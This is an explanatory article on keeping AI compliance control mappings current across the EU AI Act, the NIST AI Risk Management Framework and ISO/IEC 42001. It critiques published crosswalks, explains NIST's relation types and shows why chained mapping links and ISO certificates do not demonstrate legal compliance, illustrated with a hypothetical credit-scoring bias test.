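# Keeping AI control mappings current as regulations change

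## What control mappings are and which rules they cover

A control mapping is a record that links an organisation's safeguards to the rules they help it follow. The practice is familiar from cybersecurity and privacy, and organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted it because several laws, standards and official frameworks now apply to the same piece of work.

Each safeguard in the record is a control, which can be technical, like an access restriction, or procedural, like a review before launch. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, defines a control as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk", and a note to the definition adds that controls do not always have the effect people assume. A requirement is one thing that a law, standard or framework calls for, identified by an article, clause or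 subcategory number. Some mappings link the requirements of one document directly to those of another, without going through a company's controls. A published table of these direct links is called a crosswalk.

A finished control mapping still needs ongoing updates because the rules it covers keep changing. The European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026, two years after publishing it, so even a careful mapping finished that spring may have been partly wrong by August. The United States is revising its main voluntary framework, and standards bodies reissue their texts under new numbers.

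### One bias test and its record

A hypothetical software company sells a credit-scoring model to banks in Europe and the United States. Before each release, its validation staff run the new model on past loan applications not used in training. They compare approval and error rates between men and women, between age groups and, where the company may lawfully hold the data, between ethnic groups. The company delays the release if any gap exceeds a limit it set in advance.

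The company would have good reason to run this test even if no law required it, but four passages in three outside documents also relate to it. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the AI Act currently requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data sets for harmful or discriminatory biases, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Article 17, as given on the Commission's *Article 17* page, requires the same developers to keep written procedures for testing before, during and after development, and to set how often they test. Measure 2.11 of the framework from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. Clause 8.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers assessing an AI system's impact on individuals, groups and societies.

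The company's record for the test might look like the table below. Every row lists the same control, the pre-release bias test, and the same owner, the head of model validation.

| Requirement | Edition | Relation of test to requirement | Evidence | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10(2)(f) and (g) | Consolidated text of 27 July 2026 | Intersecting | Test report, plus a separate examination of the data sets | March 2027, or on any amendment |
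| EU AI Act, Article 17(1)(d) | Consolidated text of 27 July 2026 | Subset | Written test procedure, release log | March 2027, or on any amendment |
| NIST framework, Measure 2.11 | Version 1.0, January 2023 | Subset | Test report | When NIST publishes its revision |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 8.4 | First edition, December 2023 | Subset | Impact assessment citing the test report | Before the next annual audit |

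No row is marked "equal". The test measures the model's outputs, while Article 10 covers the data that went into it, so the two overlap but neither contains the other. Article 17 requires a set of testing procedures, and this test is only one of them. NIST's definition of bias includes more than imbalance between demographic groups, so comparing approval rates covers only part of Measure 2.11.

Many mappings leave out the relation column. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) point out that readers of such a mapping must go back to both documents and work out the relationship themselves. Their NIST report, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, offers five relation types (equal, subset, superset, intersecting and unrelated). A loose mapping can still be useful if its makers state how loose it is. *Building the ethical AI framework of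 the future* (2026) links a bias check on data to broad duties in the AI Act and to two of NIST's functions, and it describes the match as one of purpose, not of article-by-article compliance. An engineer could use that table to find the right part of the Act, but a lawyer could not use it to show that the company had complied.

The edition column matters because titles and numbers can be misleading. The European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard on 13 March 2026, so the 2023 text now also circulates as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. Someone comparing only the years would think the standard had a new edition and might remap everything unnecessarily.

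*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), a proposal for establishing who really makes each decision in an organisation, warns that a control can be perfectly mapped and still go unenforced. A policy document requiring the bias test is therefore weak evidence that the test is carried out. Dated reports from releases, naming who ran the test and who approved the result, are much stronger evidence.

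The company can then offer one test report to several audiences. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes a single register that a company shows, suitably framed, to a certification auditor, a business partner interested in NIST alignment and an EU market-surveillance authority. The auditor uses the test report to check whether the company has a working procedure. The partner may ask who ran the test, because NIST's Measure 1.3 calls for independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The EU authority is concerned with this particular model and will expect to find the data-set examination beside the test report.

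### The three main instruments

Dhiman compares the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and concludes that they serve different purposes: the Act sets out what an organisation must legally do, the NIST framework covers how it should manage AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how it should govern its AI work as a whole. But they overlap considerably. All three make risk management the central activity and call for it throughout a system's life, along with documentation and human oversight.

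The EU AI Act is binding law that sets duties based on the system and each party's role. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are classified by their use or by the product they are part of. Assessing people's creditworthiness is one of the high-risk uses the Act lists. A provider places a system on the market and a deployer uses it professionally, so in the example the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers selling into the EU wherever they are established, so the company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters.

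Articles 9 to 15 hold the requirements for the high-risk system itself:

- Article 9: risk management
- Article 10: data and data governance
- Article 11: technical documentation
- Article 12: record-keeping through logs
- Article 13: transparency towards deployers
- Article 14: human oversight
- Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 17 also requires the provider's organisation to have a quality management system. Not all of this applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

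These articles are short and general, and the EU leaves the technical detail to standards. The European Ombudsman dates this division of labour to 1985, when EU product legislation began to confine itself to "essential requirements". For the AI Act, the European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard supporting particular articles. The Commission checks their draft against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard and carries a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a system built in line with it meets the requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because the authority must now show that the system does not conform. Each standard cited in the Journal also has an annex that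 maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses.

The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", according to the Act's text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* page. If a standard covered only logging, the software company could follow it fully and would still have to show by other means that its data met Article 10. Article 17 requires the provider to document those other means if a harmonised standard does not cover every relevant requirement or the provider applies only part of it.

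Publishing a standard also does not by itself create a presumption of conformity. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), a notice from the British standards body dated 24 July, reported the publication of a European standard written to support Article 17. The Commission announced its reference in the Official Journal only on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). For nearly three months, a provider could buy and follow the standard without gaining the presumption. A mapping that recorded the standard's number but not its legal status would not have shown the change.

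NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, by contrast, is voluntary. NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023 for organisations of any size in any sector. The framework has four functions, each divided into categories and numbered subcategories. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture. Map establishes what a system is for, who it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers deciding which risks to treat and with what resources.

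The bias test belongs to Measure, but Measure 2.11 refers to the risks an organisation identified under Map. If nobody at the software company had asked which groups the model might treat unfairly, the test could work correctly but check the wrong groups. NIST also states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and lets users choose which categories to apply. A company's claim to be "aligned with NIST" therefore means little without a list of the subcategories it adopted. The version matters too, because NIST is now revising the text.

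Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It governs an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and reviews through which it runs its AI work. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements for that system, and Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives. As Mohandas explains in a guide to the standard, an organisation need not implement all 38, but it must justify including or excluding each one in a document called the Statement of Applicability. A certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year in between.

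Because the subjects differ, an auditor can certify that the software company has a sound process for assessing its models' effects without establishing that any one credit-scoring model meets the AI Act. The conceptions of risk also differ. EU law classes the model as high-risk because its use is on a list, even if the company's own measurements find small gaps between groups. Dhiman advises recording both the measurement and the legal classification, and never letting a favourable measurement overwrite the classification. That seems right, since the two are about different things and an average of them would describe neither.

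Sector rules also apply, especially to banks and medical devices. Sometimes lawmakers have written the mapping into the law. Under Article 17, a bank that builds its own scoring model, and so becomes the provider, can meet most of the duty to have a quality management system by complying with EU rules on internal governance. The exceptions are the risk management system, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents.

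### The case for a common control library

Without a shared structure, companies tend to handle each instrument in a different department. In Dhiman's account, the security team pursues ISO/IEC 42001 as an extension of its existing information-security certificate, the engineers take up the NIST framework, and the lawyers read the AI Act on their own. The company ends up with several AI system inventories, risk registers and monitoring reports, which may not agree.

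The usual remedy is a common control library, a single internal set of controls, each linked to every requirement it serves. The validation team then runs the bias test once per release instead of once per framework. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a governance framework for transport systems, reports that work on company AI governance has recently converged on this idea. The libraries can be small. Credo AI, which makes AI governance software, published one in 2025 with 42 controls for 50 risk scenarios.

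A library reduces duplicated work, the advantage people mention first, and also makes gaps visible. Scarfone and colleagues say a mapping should show, among other things, which parts of a second standard the first does not address. In the example, the software company can see from the "intersecting" label on Article 10 that it needs another control to examine the data sets themselves. A library also needs a single inventory of AI systems, so a newly bought model cannot be on the lawyers' list but missing from the engineers'. Some of this work is unavoidable. NIST's framework calls for organisations to document their legal requirements and keep an inventory, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires them to determine which outside requirements their management system will address.

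Common sense strongly supports using a common library, but there is little data on how much effort one saves. Dhiman does not measure this, and leaves it to future work to compare the number of duplicated controls with and without a library. *UGAF-ITS* adds that these libraries assume a single enterprise is in charge, which is not true of most transport systems of the kind it studies.

### Three ways a mapping can mislead

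Version drift is the growing mismatch between a mapping and the current text, status, date or name of the documents it maps. For example, until July 2026 the software company could have cited Article 10(5) as its permission to use data on ethnic origin in the bias test. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page shows that the amendment deleted that paragraph and put the permission in a new Article 4a.

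False equivalence means treating a mapped pair as interchangeable when satisfying one side does not satisfy the other. The company would make this mistake if it marked the bias test and Article 10 as "equal" and then skipped examining its data sets because the model's outputs had passed.

Displacement occurs when substantive safety work goes undone because time, money or attention went to demonstrating compliance. For example, the validation team might spend the weeks before a release rewriting one test report for three audiences, and so never investigate why the model rejects so many older applicants.

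A well-kept record offers some protection against drift, which the edition column exposes, and false equivalence, which the relation column exposes, but it has no column for displacement. A team that investigated the rejections and a team that did not could have identical mappings, so evidence of displacement has to come from how people spend their time and what happens to the systems.

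## NIST's crosswalk between its AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST hosts a crosswalk between its AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001, which gives companies that want to follow both a starting point. It is a PDF table with the framework's subcategories on the left and references to the ISO/IEC standard on the right. The file lists no author, but NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page credits it to Microsoft. The crosswalk is useful for finding where the standard covers each topic, but it is much less reliable as a list of equivalents, because some pairs cover quite different work and the table doesn't mark which ones.

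### What the table contains

The crosswalk maps each of the framework's 72 subcategories to at least one item in ISO/IEC 42001. Most of these items come from Annex B, which gives guidance on the controls in Annex A under matching numbers, so B.4.2 is the guidance for control A.4.2. All 38 controls appear at least once.

Many of the crosswalk's links carry little information, although its coverage appears complete. B.5.4, on assessing a system's impact on individuals and groups, is mapped to 16 subcategories, and B.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring, is mapped to 15. Govern 4.3, on testing and incidents, is mapped to nine parts of the standard. Clause 4.2 of the standard, on the needs and expectations of interested parties, is missing from the crosswalk, and a reader cannot tell whether Microsoft judged it irrelevant or missed it.

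The right-hand column of the crosswalk is headed "ISO/IEC FDIS 42001". FDIS stands for final draft international standard, the version that national standards bodies vote on before publication. Voting on this draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, according to its cover. ISO/IEC published the first edition that December, but three years later the crosswalk still cites the draft.

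The differences between the draft and the published standard probably do little harm in this case, because final drafts normally change only in small editorial ways before publication. The control numbers in Microsoft's table also match those in the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2024* (2026), which maps the published standard onto a free catalogue of controls. A few titles differ slightly, with Microsoft's table using "individuals and groups of individuals" where the later mapping has "individuals or groups of individuals". But users have to make this comparison to learn that the draft is close enough, and they can't make it properly without buying the standard.

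Copying errors are a bigger nuisance. Govern 5.2 appears twice, matched to different ISO/IEC 42001 entries each time. The Govern 3.2 row gives B.3.2 the title "Management review inputs", which belongs to clause 9.3.2. The number is probably right, since Govern 3.2 and B.3.2 both cover roles and responsibilities. The Map 1.4 row, on business value, is harder to correct. It gives B.2.2 the title "Customers", but B.2.2 covers the AI policy and B.10.4 covers customers. Either could plausibly belong there.

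### Inventories and decommissioning

Two rows show how much paired items can differ. The rows around them match sensibly, with Govern 2.2 on training paired with clause 7.2 on competence, for example, so a shifted column in the PDF did not cause the mismatches.

NIST's Govern 1.6 calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, with resources that reflect the organisation's risk priorities. Microsoft matched it with five references, B.4.2 to B.4.6, which cover resource documentation, data, tools, computing and people. An inventory lists the AI systems a company has, while resource documentation records what those systems depend on. The software company from the earlier example could keep excellent records of the data, tools and staff behind its credit-scoring model while its marketing team used a purchased chatbot that nobody had listed. Its resource documentation might satisfy an auditor who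 looked only at the scoring model, but its inventory would be incomplete. Conversely, a spreadsheet naming every system would meet much of Govern 1.6 even if it recorded no training data sets.

The crosswalk may pair Govern 1.6 with B.4 partly because both refer to resources. In Govern 1.6, "resourced" is about funding and staffing the inventory, while the "resources" in B.4 are the inputs an AI system needs.

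Checking a mapped pair by its titles can introduce errors. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page titles A.4.2 "AI system inventory and documentation", which makes it look almost identical to Govern 1.6. Microsoft's table and the Secure Controls Framework both call A.4.2 "Resource documentation". The page also calls A.4.5 "AI system continuity and resilience", where the other two have "System and computing resources", so its titles are a poor guide to the standard.

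The Govern 1.7 row has a wider gap. This subcategory calls for procedures to decommission and phase out AI systems safely, but the crosswalk maps it only to B.6.2.6, which covers operation and monitoring. Aviso Consultancy, a British firm, lists system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support as the minimum an organisation should define under that control, and does not include retirement. The software company could meet that minimum for an old credit model and still have no plan for switching it off, moving the banks to its replacement or deciding what happens to applicants' data.

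ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, reads ISO/IEC 42001's wider group of life-cycle controls, A.6, as including decommissioning, so it would be wrong to conclude that the standard ignores retirement. The NIST framework also connects operation and retirement in Manage 4.1, which lists decommissioning among the things a monitoring plan should include. But Microsoft's row cites only one control, and that control's minimum content does not cover retirement.

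A row in this crosswalk indicates only that two passages are related. It does not record whether meeting one helps to meet the other, how much they overlap, who made the judgement or why. Copies can lose even the context that the original has. For example, myctrl.tools' *System and computing resources* page lists Govern 1.6, Map 2.1 and Measure 2.12 beside B.4.5 and credits the "Microsoft/NIST AI RMF to ISO 42001 Crosswalk". The page omits "FDIS" from the crosswalk's name and maps the ISO/IEC control to the NIST subcategories, the reverse of Microsoft's layout.

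### Who writes the crosswalks and what NIST checks

NIST's website lists crosswalks that others submit, alongside a few of its own, so a listed crosswalk is not necessarily NIST's judgement. A crosswalk must map the framework to something that anyone can use online free of charge, reflect the framework's contents accurately, and not advertise a product or service. NIST staff check each submission against these conditions before posting it.

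The accuracy condition covers only NIST's side of the table, so a submitter could still misrepresent the other document or pair items poorly. NIST also states that listing a crosswalk does not mean that it endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other. The condition about free resources is hard to reconcile with ISO/IEC 42001, which is for sale. The Secure Controls Framework leaves the standard's text out of its mapping and tells readers to buy a licensed copy.

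| Mapped to the NIST framework | Provider | Date on the list |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Microsoft | None |
| ISO/IEC 23894, revised | INCITS/AI | August 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | INCITS/AI | August 2025 |
| Singapore's AI Verify (to NIST's generative AI profile) | Singapore's IMDA | May 2025 |
| Korea's guidebook for trustworthy AI | Korea's TTA | December 2024 |
| Japan's AI guidelines for business, in two parts | Japan's AI Safety Institute | April and September 2024 |
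| ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339 | INCITS | April 2024 |
| A taxonomy of trustworthiness | CLTC, UC Berkeley | December 2023 |
| Singapore's AI Verify (to framework version 1.0) | NIST | October 2023 |
| BSA's framework for trust in AI | BSA, a software trade group | April 2023 |
| OECD recommendation, proposed EU AI Act and US documents | NIST | January 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 final draft, superseded | NIST | January 2023 |

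Microsoft's entry is the only one without a date, but one of NIST's own entries is more outdated. Its January 2023 crosswalk covers the proposed EU AI Act. Lawmakers changed that text before publishing the Act in 2024 and amended the Act in 2026, so a company relying on the crosswalk today would be mapping to a superseded proposal.

The two entries for ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk management, show how an update can work. NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) also mapped a final draft, but it had a note under the title warning readers that it did. More than two and a half years later, INCITS, a US committee for information-technology standards, supplied a version for the published text, and NIST marked the old one as superseded. The revised crosswalk explains its notation and identifies clause 6.2, on communication and consultation, as having no counterpart in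 the framework.

INCITS has also left cells empty. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* has a dash beside 8 of the framework's 19 categories, including all four under Manage. Some of these gaps reflect the standard's subject, since ISO/IEC 42005 deals only with impact assessments. The crosswalk is also labelled inconsistently, as its title names the standard but its column heading says "DIS", a draft from an earlier stage. Another INCITS crosswalk on NIST's site, for ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339, opens by explaining its purpose. It leaves "safe" and "privacy-enhanced" in the NIST framework unmatched, along with "controllability" and "predictability" in ISO/IEC 5339.

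Empty cells like these show a company where it has new work to do, but Microsoft's table has no empty cells. For Govern 1.7, an empty cell with a note about the life-cycle controls would have been more helpful than a link to B.6.2.6.

*National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) describes NIST's stricter catalogue for cybersecurity and privacy mappings. Each mapping goes through a public comment period, and its entry lists the versions of both documents, the developer, a contact and the posting date. When several mappings cover the same two documents, Keller and colleagues advise users to prefer ones from the owner of the mapped document, ones that NIST has made or validated, and ones that describe the relationships instead of merely pointing to them. Microsoft's crosswalk would rank low on all three criteria. Keller and colleagues add that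 even a well-made entry does not show that an organisation complies with anything.

### How NIST describes a link

That catalogue uses the method in NIST IR 8477, a 2024 report by Scarfone and colleagues. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy, so it does not bind anyone compiling an AI crosswalk, but they expect it to work for any kind of content. A mapper first writes down the mapping's purpose, then chooses a style of relationship before judging each pair and recording a reason.

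The statement of purpose should identify the intended users, why they need the mapping, what kinds of things it links, in which direction, and how exhaustive it is. One sentence can be enough, such as "Risk officers need to know how meeting standard A helps with the recommendations of standard B." Direction matters here because meeting B might do very little to help meet A. Scarfone and colleagues advise recording the strongest direct links, since a mapping that includes every tenuous link loses its value. They also suggest having other experts review a sample before the work continues, to reduce the effect of one person's bias.

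The report describes four ready-made styles and lets mappers propose others:

- A concept crosswalk records that two things are related and nothing more.
- A supportive mapping records how doing one thing helps to achieve another.
- A set theory mapping records how much the content of two things overlaps.
- A structural mapping records which parts of a document belong to which, such as the categories within a NIST function.

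Scarfone and colleagues accept a bare crosswalk for pointing readers to further information, or when the mappers have little time. They insist more strongly on a stated purpose for such a crosswalk, because users have nothing else to help them interpret the links. The lack of a stated purpose is therefore a bigger weakness in Microsoft's table than the lack of link types.

The set theory style uses the same five relation types, from equal to unrelated, that the software company chose from for its own record. Each judgement also needs a rationale, which can be syntactic (comparing the wording), semantic (comparing the meaning) or functional (comparing the results of carrying out the text). The choice of rationale can change which relation type applies. For example, NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks each have an item on managing identities and credentials, with nearly identical wording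 except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The two items intersect syntactically but are equal semantically, provided both words mean the same people.

The supportive style has its own relation types: supports, is supported by, identical (the same words), equivalent (the same meaning in different words), contrary and no relationship. "Contrary" records conflicts, which the set relations can't. If one rule required the software company to delete applicants' data after a decision and another required it to keep the data for audits, a mapping that used set relations could only mark the two rules as intersecting.

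A "supports" link can also have one of three properties, which the bias test illustrates. Comparing approval rates is an *example of* evaluating fairness, since other methods exist. Documenting the results is *integral to* Measure 2.11, which calls for it. Identifying the groups the model might treat unfairly *precedes* the test, because the team must know the groups to choose its comparisons.

Mappers can turn any typed mapping into a bare crosswalk by deleting the types, but adding types to a crosswalk takes expert judgement. Software can convert "equal", "subset" and "superset" into supportive relations, but not "intersects", which records that two things overlap but not how.

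### Four rows retyped

Suppose the software company already works to ISO/IEC 42001 and wants to know how far that work achieves the outcomes in the NIST framework. The direction is then from ISO/IEC to NIST, and a functional rationale makes sense, because the company cares about what its work accomplishes. Four pairs from Microsoft's table might look like this:

| ISO/IEC reference | NIST subcategory | Set relation, ISO/IEC to NIST | Supportive relation | Reason |
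|---|---|---|---|---|
| B.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Measure 2.4, monitoring in production | Superset | Is supported by (integral to) | Monitoring is part of the control, which also covers repairs, updates and support |
| B.4.2, resource documentation | Govern 1.6, inventory | Intersecting | Supports (example of) | The records describe known systems but may not list every system |
| B.5.4, impact on individuals and groups | Measure 2.11, fairness and bias | Intersecting | Supports (example of) | An assessment can examine unfair treatment among other harms, without a statistical test |
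| B.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Govern 1.7, decommissioning | Unrelated | No relationship | The control's minimum content leaves out retirement |

These are judgements, and another expert could reasonably change some of them. A strict reader might call the monitoring pair intersecting, since Measure 2.4 refers to components that the organisation identified under Map. The decommissioning pair would intersect if the company's operating plan covered retirement. Writing down the reasons for each judgement lets a colleague check and dispute them.

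Control B.6.2.6 appears at both the top and bottom of the table, with opposite results. The company has probably done what NIST calls for on monitoring in production, but it still has everything to do on decommissioning. Microsoft's rows for these two pairs look the same.

The relationship changes from superset to subset when the mapping runs from the NIST framework to ISO/IEC 42001. A company that had started from the NIST framework and achieved Measure 2.4 would have met only part of B.6.2.6, because it might have no arrangements for repairs or support. It would therefore have work to do that the company in the first example did not.

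### A typed mapping of the same standard

The Secure Controls Framework applies the set theory style to ISO/IEC 42001 on a large scale. Its mapping, dated 27 March 2026, links the standard's clauses and Annex A controls to the framework's own controls and gives a rationale, relation type and strength score for each link. Other files map other documents to the framework's controls in the same way, so any company can adopt it as a common control library.

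More detail has not prevented labelling errors. The header of the Secure Controls Framework file lists the standard as "ISO 42001:2024" in one line and, correctly, as "ISO 42001:2023" in another. The wrong date may be a typing error, or it may come from a national adoption, since the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) issued an identical text in July 2024. Either way, there is no separate 2024 edition to look for. The companion file, the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026), misprints the number of NIST's framework, which is AI 100-1. The catalogue has also been updated since March, as STIG Viewer's *Secure Controls Framework* page cites release 2026.2.

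The meaning of "subset" depends on the direction of the mapping. The software company's record mapped the control to the requirement, so "subset" meant that the bias test met only part of the requirement. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* guide defines the relation from the requirement to the control, so "subset" means that the control covers the whole requirement and more. Someone who copied "subset" from the company's record into an STRM mapping without noting its direction would record a gap as full coverage.

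Most links to ISO/IEC 42001 are not subsets. Clause 4.1, on understanding the organisation and its context, has eleven links, of which ten are "intersects with". Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set theory style mainly where there are few "intersects with" links, because these give the user so little to act on. The guide scores the strength of a link from 1 to 10, but across clause 4.1 and the Annex A controls every "intersects" link scores 5 and every "subset" link scores 10, so the score only repeats the link type. A written reason would be more useful, and the notes column has room for one, but for clause 4.1 it contains a complaint about the standard's mention of climate change.

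Even so, the typed mapping is a useful check on Microsoft's pairs, because the catalogue maps the NIST framework too. The Secure Controls Framework links Govern 1.6 to a control for keeping an inventory of AI systems (AAT-02). It links that control to ISO/IEC's A.4.4 on tools and A.4.5 on computing, but not to A.4.2 on resource documentation. It links Govern 1.7 to controls on decommissioning, secure disposal and outdated technology. None of these is linked to A.6.2.6, which is linked only to two controls for monitoring deployed systems. The catalogue therefore shows no overlap for the decommissioning pair, and only a partial overlap, with different ISO/IEC controls, for the inventory pair.

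### Why links do not chain

A NIST subcategory and an ISO/IEC clause can link to the same control in such a catalogue without being related to each other. For example, Govern 1.7, which covers retiring AI systems, has a link to PRM-07, a control on managing changes during secure development. PRM-07 also has a link to A.3.3, which covers how people report concerns. Joining the two links would connect retiring an AI system to running a reporting channel for staff, a link no one reading the two texts would have made.

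A hypothetical example shows why this happens. Suppose documents A, B and C each contain ten elements, A and B share seven, and B and C share seven. A and C could then share as few as four.

Suppose the elements of B are numbered 1 to 10. A might contain elements 1 to 7 and C elements 4 to 10, so each shares seven with B, but only 4, 5, 6 and 7 are in all three. If the remaining three elements of A differ from the remaining three of C, A and C share four. They cannot share fewer, because two groups of seven drawn from the same ten must overlap by at least 7 + 7 − 10 = 4.

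If a document D shares seven of C's ten elements, the three it lacks could be among the four that C has in common with A. A and D are therefore guaranteed to share only one element (4 + 7 − 10 = 1). With another link of the same kind, the guaranteed overlap falls to zero.

In general, if each document has *n* elements and each neighbouring pair shares *s*, then *k* links guarantee an overlap of *n* − *k*(*n* − *s*) elements, or zero if that is negative. Each link can lose *n* − *s* elements, three in this example. With stronger links, the guaranteed overlap shrinks more slowly, but it still shrinks. If neighbours shared nine of the ten elements, five links would guarantee an overlap of only five.

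These are worst cases. A and C could share all ten elements if they contained the same seven elements of B and their other three also matched. Documents about one subject often overlap more than the minimum. But a person who sees only the links cannot tell whether A and C share four elements or ten. Real requirements also don't divide into equal units, and the missing element may be the one that matters, as retirement is for Govern 1.7.

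Mappings can be chained when each requirement is a subset of the next. If everything in A is in B, and everything in B is in C, then everything in A is in C. But a catalogue's links usually run from outside documents to its own controls, so two requirements can be subsets of the same control without covering each other. For example, the Secure Controls Framework marks both A.2.2, on having an AI policy, and Govern 2.1, on defining roles and lines of communication, as subsets of its general control for AI governance. Both links have the top score of 10. According to the catalogue, a company that carried out the general control in full would meet both requirements, but one that had only written an AI policy would meet A.2.2 without having defined anyone's role.

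A common control library is safe to use only while the company actually operates the control that links the outside documents and keeps evidence of it. The risk arises when someone uses the library to infer compliance with one document from a certificate or audit result for another. Software that stores typed mappings can make this inference instantly, and the result looks like any other link.

NIST's cybersecurity catalogue has a tool that generates such indirect links, but Keller and colleagues say these links are "not considered verified nor authoritative". They add that carrying out one element does not imply compliance with the other, even where the relationship is "equal". They also warn that linked elements may differ greatly in detail. For example, a broad statement about managing credentials can be linked to a specific rule for authenticating to a cryptographic module.

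The tool was built because indirect links save time in a search. In the example given, requirement 3.4.1 in one NIST security publication links to a control in a second, which links to four subcategories of the Cybersecurity Framework. An analyst can start with those four instead of the whole framework, but still has to compare each one with the original requirement before marking it as met.

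## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the EU's own quality management standard

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a company complies with the EU AI Act, or even with Article 17, the part of the Act that most resembles the standard. European standards bodies wrote a separate standard for that article, EN 18286. It has carried a presumption of conformity since 14 October 2026, while ISO/IEC 42001 carries none.

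The mistake is easy to make because a certified company has paid an outside auditor to inspect how it manages AI, and many published tables place the standard's clauses beside the Act's articles. Dhiman observes that these tables typically imply that the instruments can largely substitute for each other once aligned.

### Article 17 beside the standard

Article 17(1) lists thirteen elements that a provider's quality management system must include, ranging from a strategy for regulatory compliance, through design, testing and data management, to a framework for the responsibilities of managers and staff. Some of these elements refer to requirements in other articles: the risk management system in Article 9, monitoring after release in Article 72 and incident reporting in Article 73. A fair comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 has to include those requirements as well.

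| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The organisation's management system, within a scope it sets | Each high-risk system, and the provider's arrangements for it |
| Risk assessment | Consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, judged by the organisation's own criteria | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Technical documentation | Whatever the organisation decides each audience needs | A file with a fixed minimum content, ready before the system goes on the market |
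| Incident reporting | A plan for telling users | A report to a public authority within a deadline |
| Who checks | An accredited certification body | For credit scoring, the provider itself, with market-surveillance authorities able to step in later |

The first thing to read on a certificate is its scope, because an organisation chooses the boundaries of the management system it puts forward for certification. The software company from the earlier example could hold a valid certificate for its customer-service tools while its credit-scoring model was outside the audit. If that model is high-risk, Article 17 of the Act applies to the company's arrangements for it, and the company cannot choose to exclude them.

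ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The company must consider effects on individuals, so its risk register would still include harm to applicants, but it decides how to rank that harm against other risks. It might rank the wrongful rejection of a few hundred older applicants below a day-long outage that would lose it a large customer. Article 9 of the EU AI Act gives the company less freedom to do this, because commercial loss is not among the harms it covers.

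ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act are most alike on documentation, where the same test report can serve both. Under the standard, the company works out what other documentation users, partners and authorities each need, while Annex IV of the Act sets a minimum, including test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The annex also requires a list of the harmonised standards the provider applied. If it applied none, it must describe its own solutions in detail and list any other relevant standards it used. That last list is the proper place for ISO/IEC 42001, as part of an explanation that an authority may accept or reject.

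The widest gap is in incident reporting. Suppose the company discovers that its model has been unlawfully rejecting applicants from one ethnic group. Under ISO/IEC 42001 it should have a plan for communicating incidents to users, so it would tell the banks. Under Article 73 it may also have to report to the market-surveillance authority, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The normal limit is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. A company could follow its ISO plan fully and still miss that deadline because it hadn't identified which authority to notify.

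Dhiman's mapping places Articles 72 and 73 of the Act in one row with clauses 9 and 10 of the standard, which cover performance evaluation and improvement. Dhiman's medical example goes from the Act to the standard, and this works because a company that monitors its released systems and reports serious incidents has plenty of evidence for both clauses. Reading the mapping from the standard to the Act can mislead, because a company can find a fault, correct it and record the correction, as clause 10 requires, without reporting it to any authority.

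The certificate has the advantage in the last row of the table. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own quality management system and technical file, then signs a declaration of conformity, with no outside review required beforehand. Dhiman notes that critics have called this reliance on self-assessment a design weakness. An ISO auditor, by contrast, comes every year, but checks against a different text and has no power to decide whether the company has complied with the law.

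### Three differences that no table removes

A company could close most of these gaps by adding controls, for example by writing a procedure for Article 73 reports and linking it to the right row. Dhiman argues that three differences would remain, because they come from what the documents are.

Legal status has the most serious consequences. Dhiman calls the use of a voluntary certificate as evidence of statutory compliance "a category error with liability consequences". Relation types such as "subset" or "equal" compare only the content of two passages. Even if a passage in the voluntary standard matched its counterpart word for word, meeting it would give a company no legal presumption in its favour.

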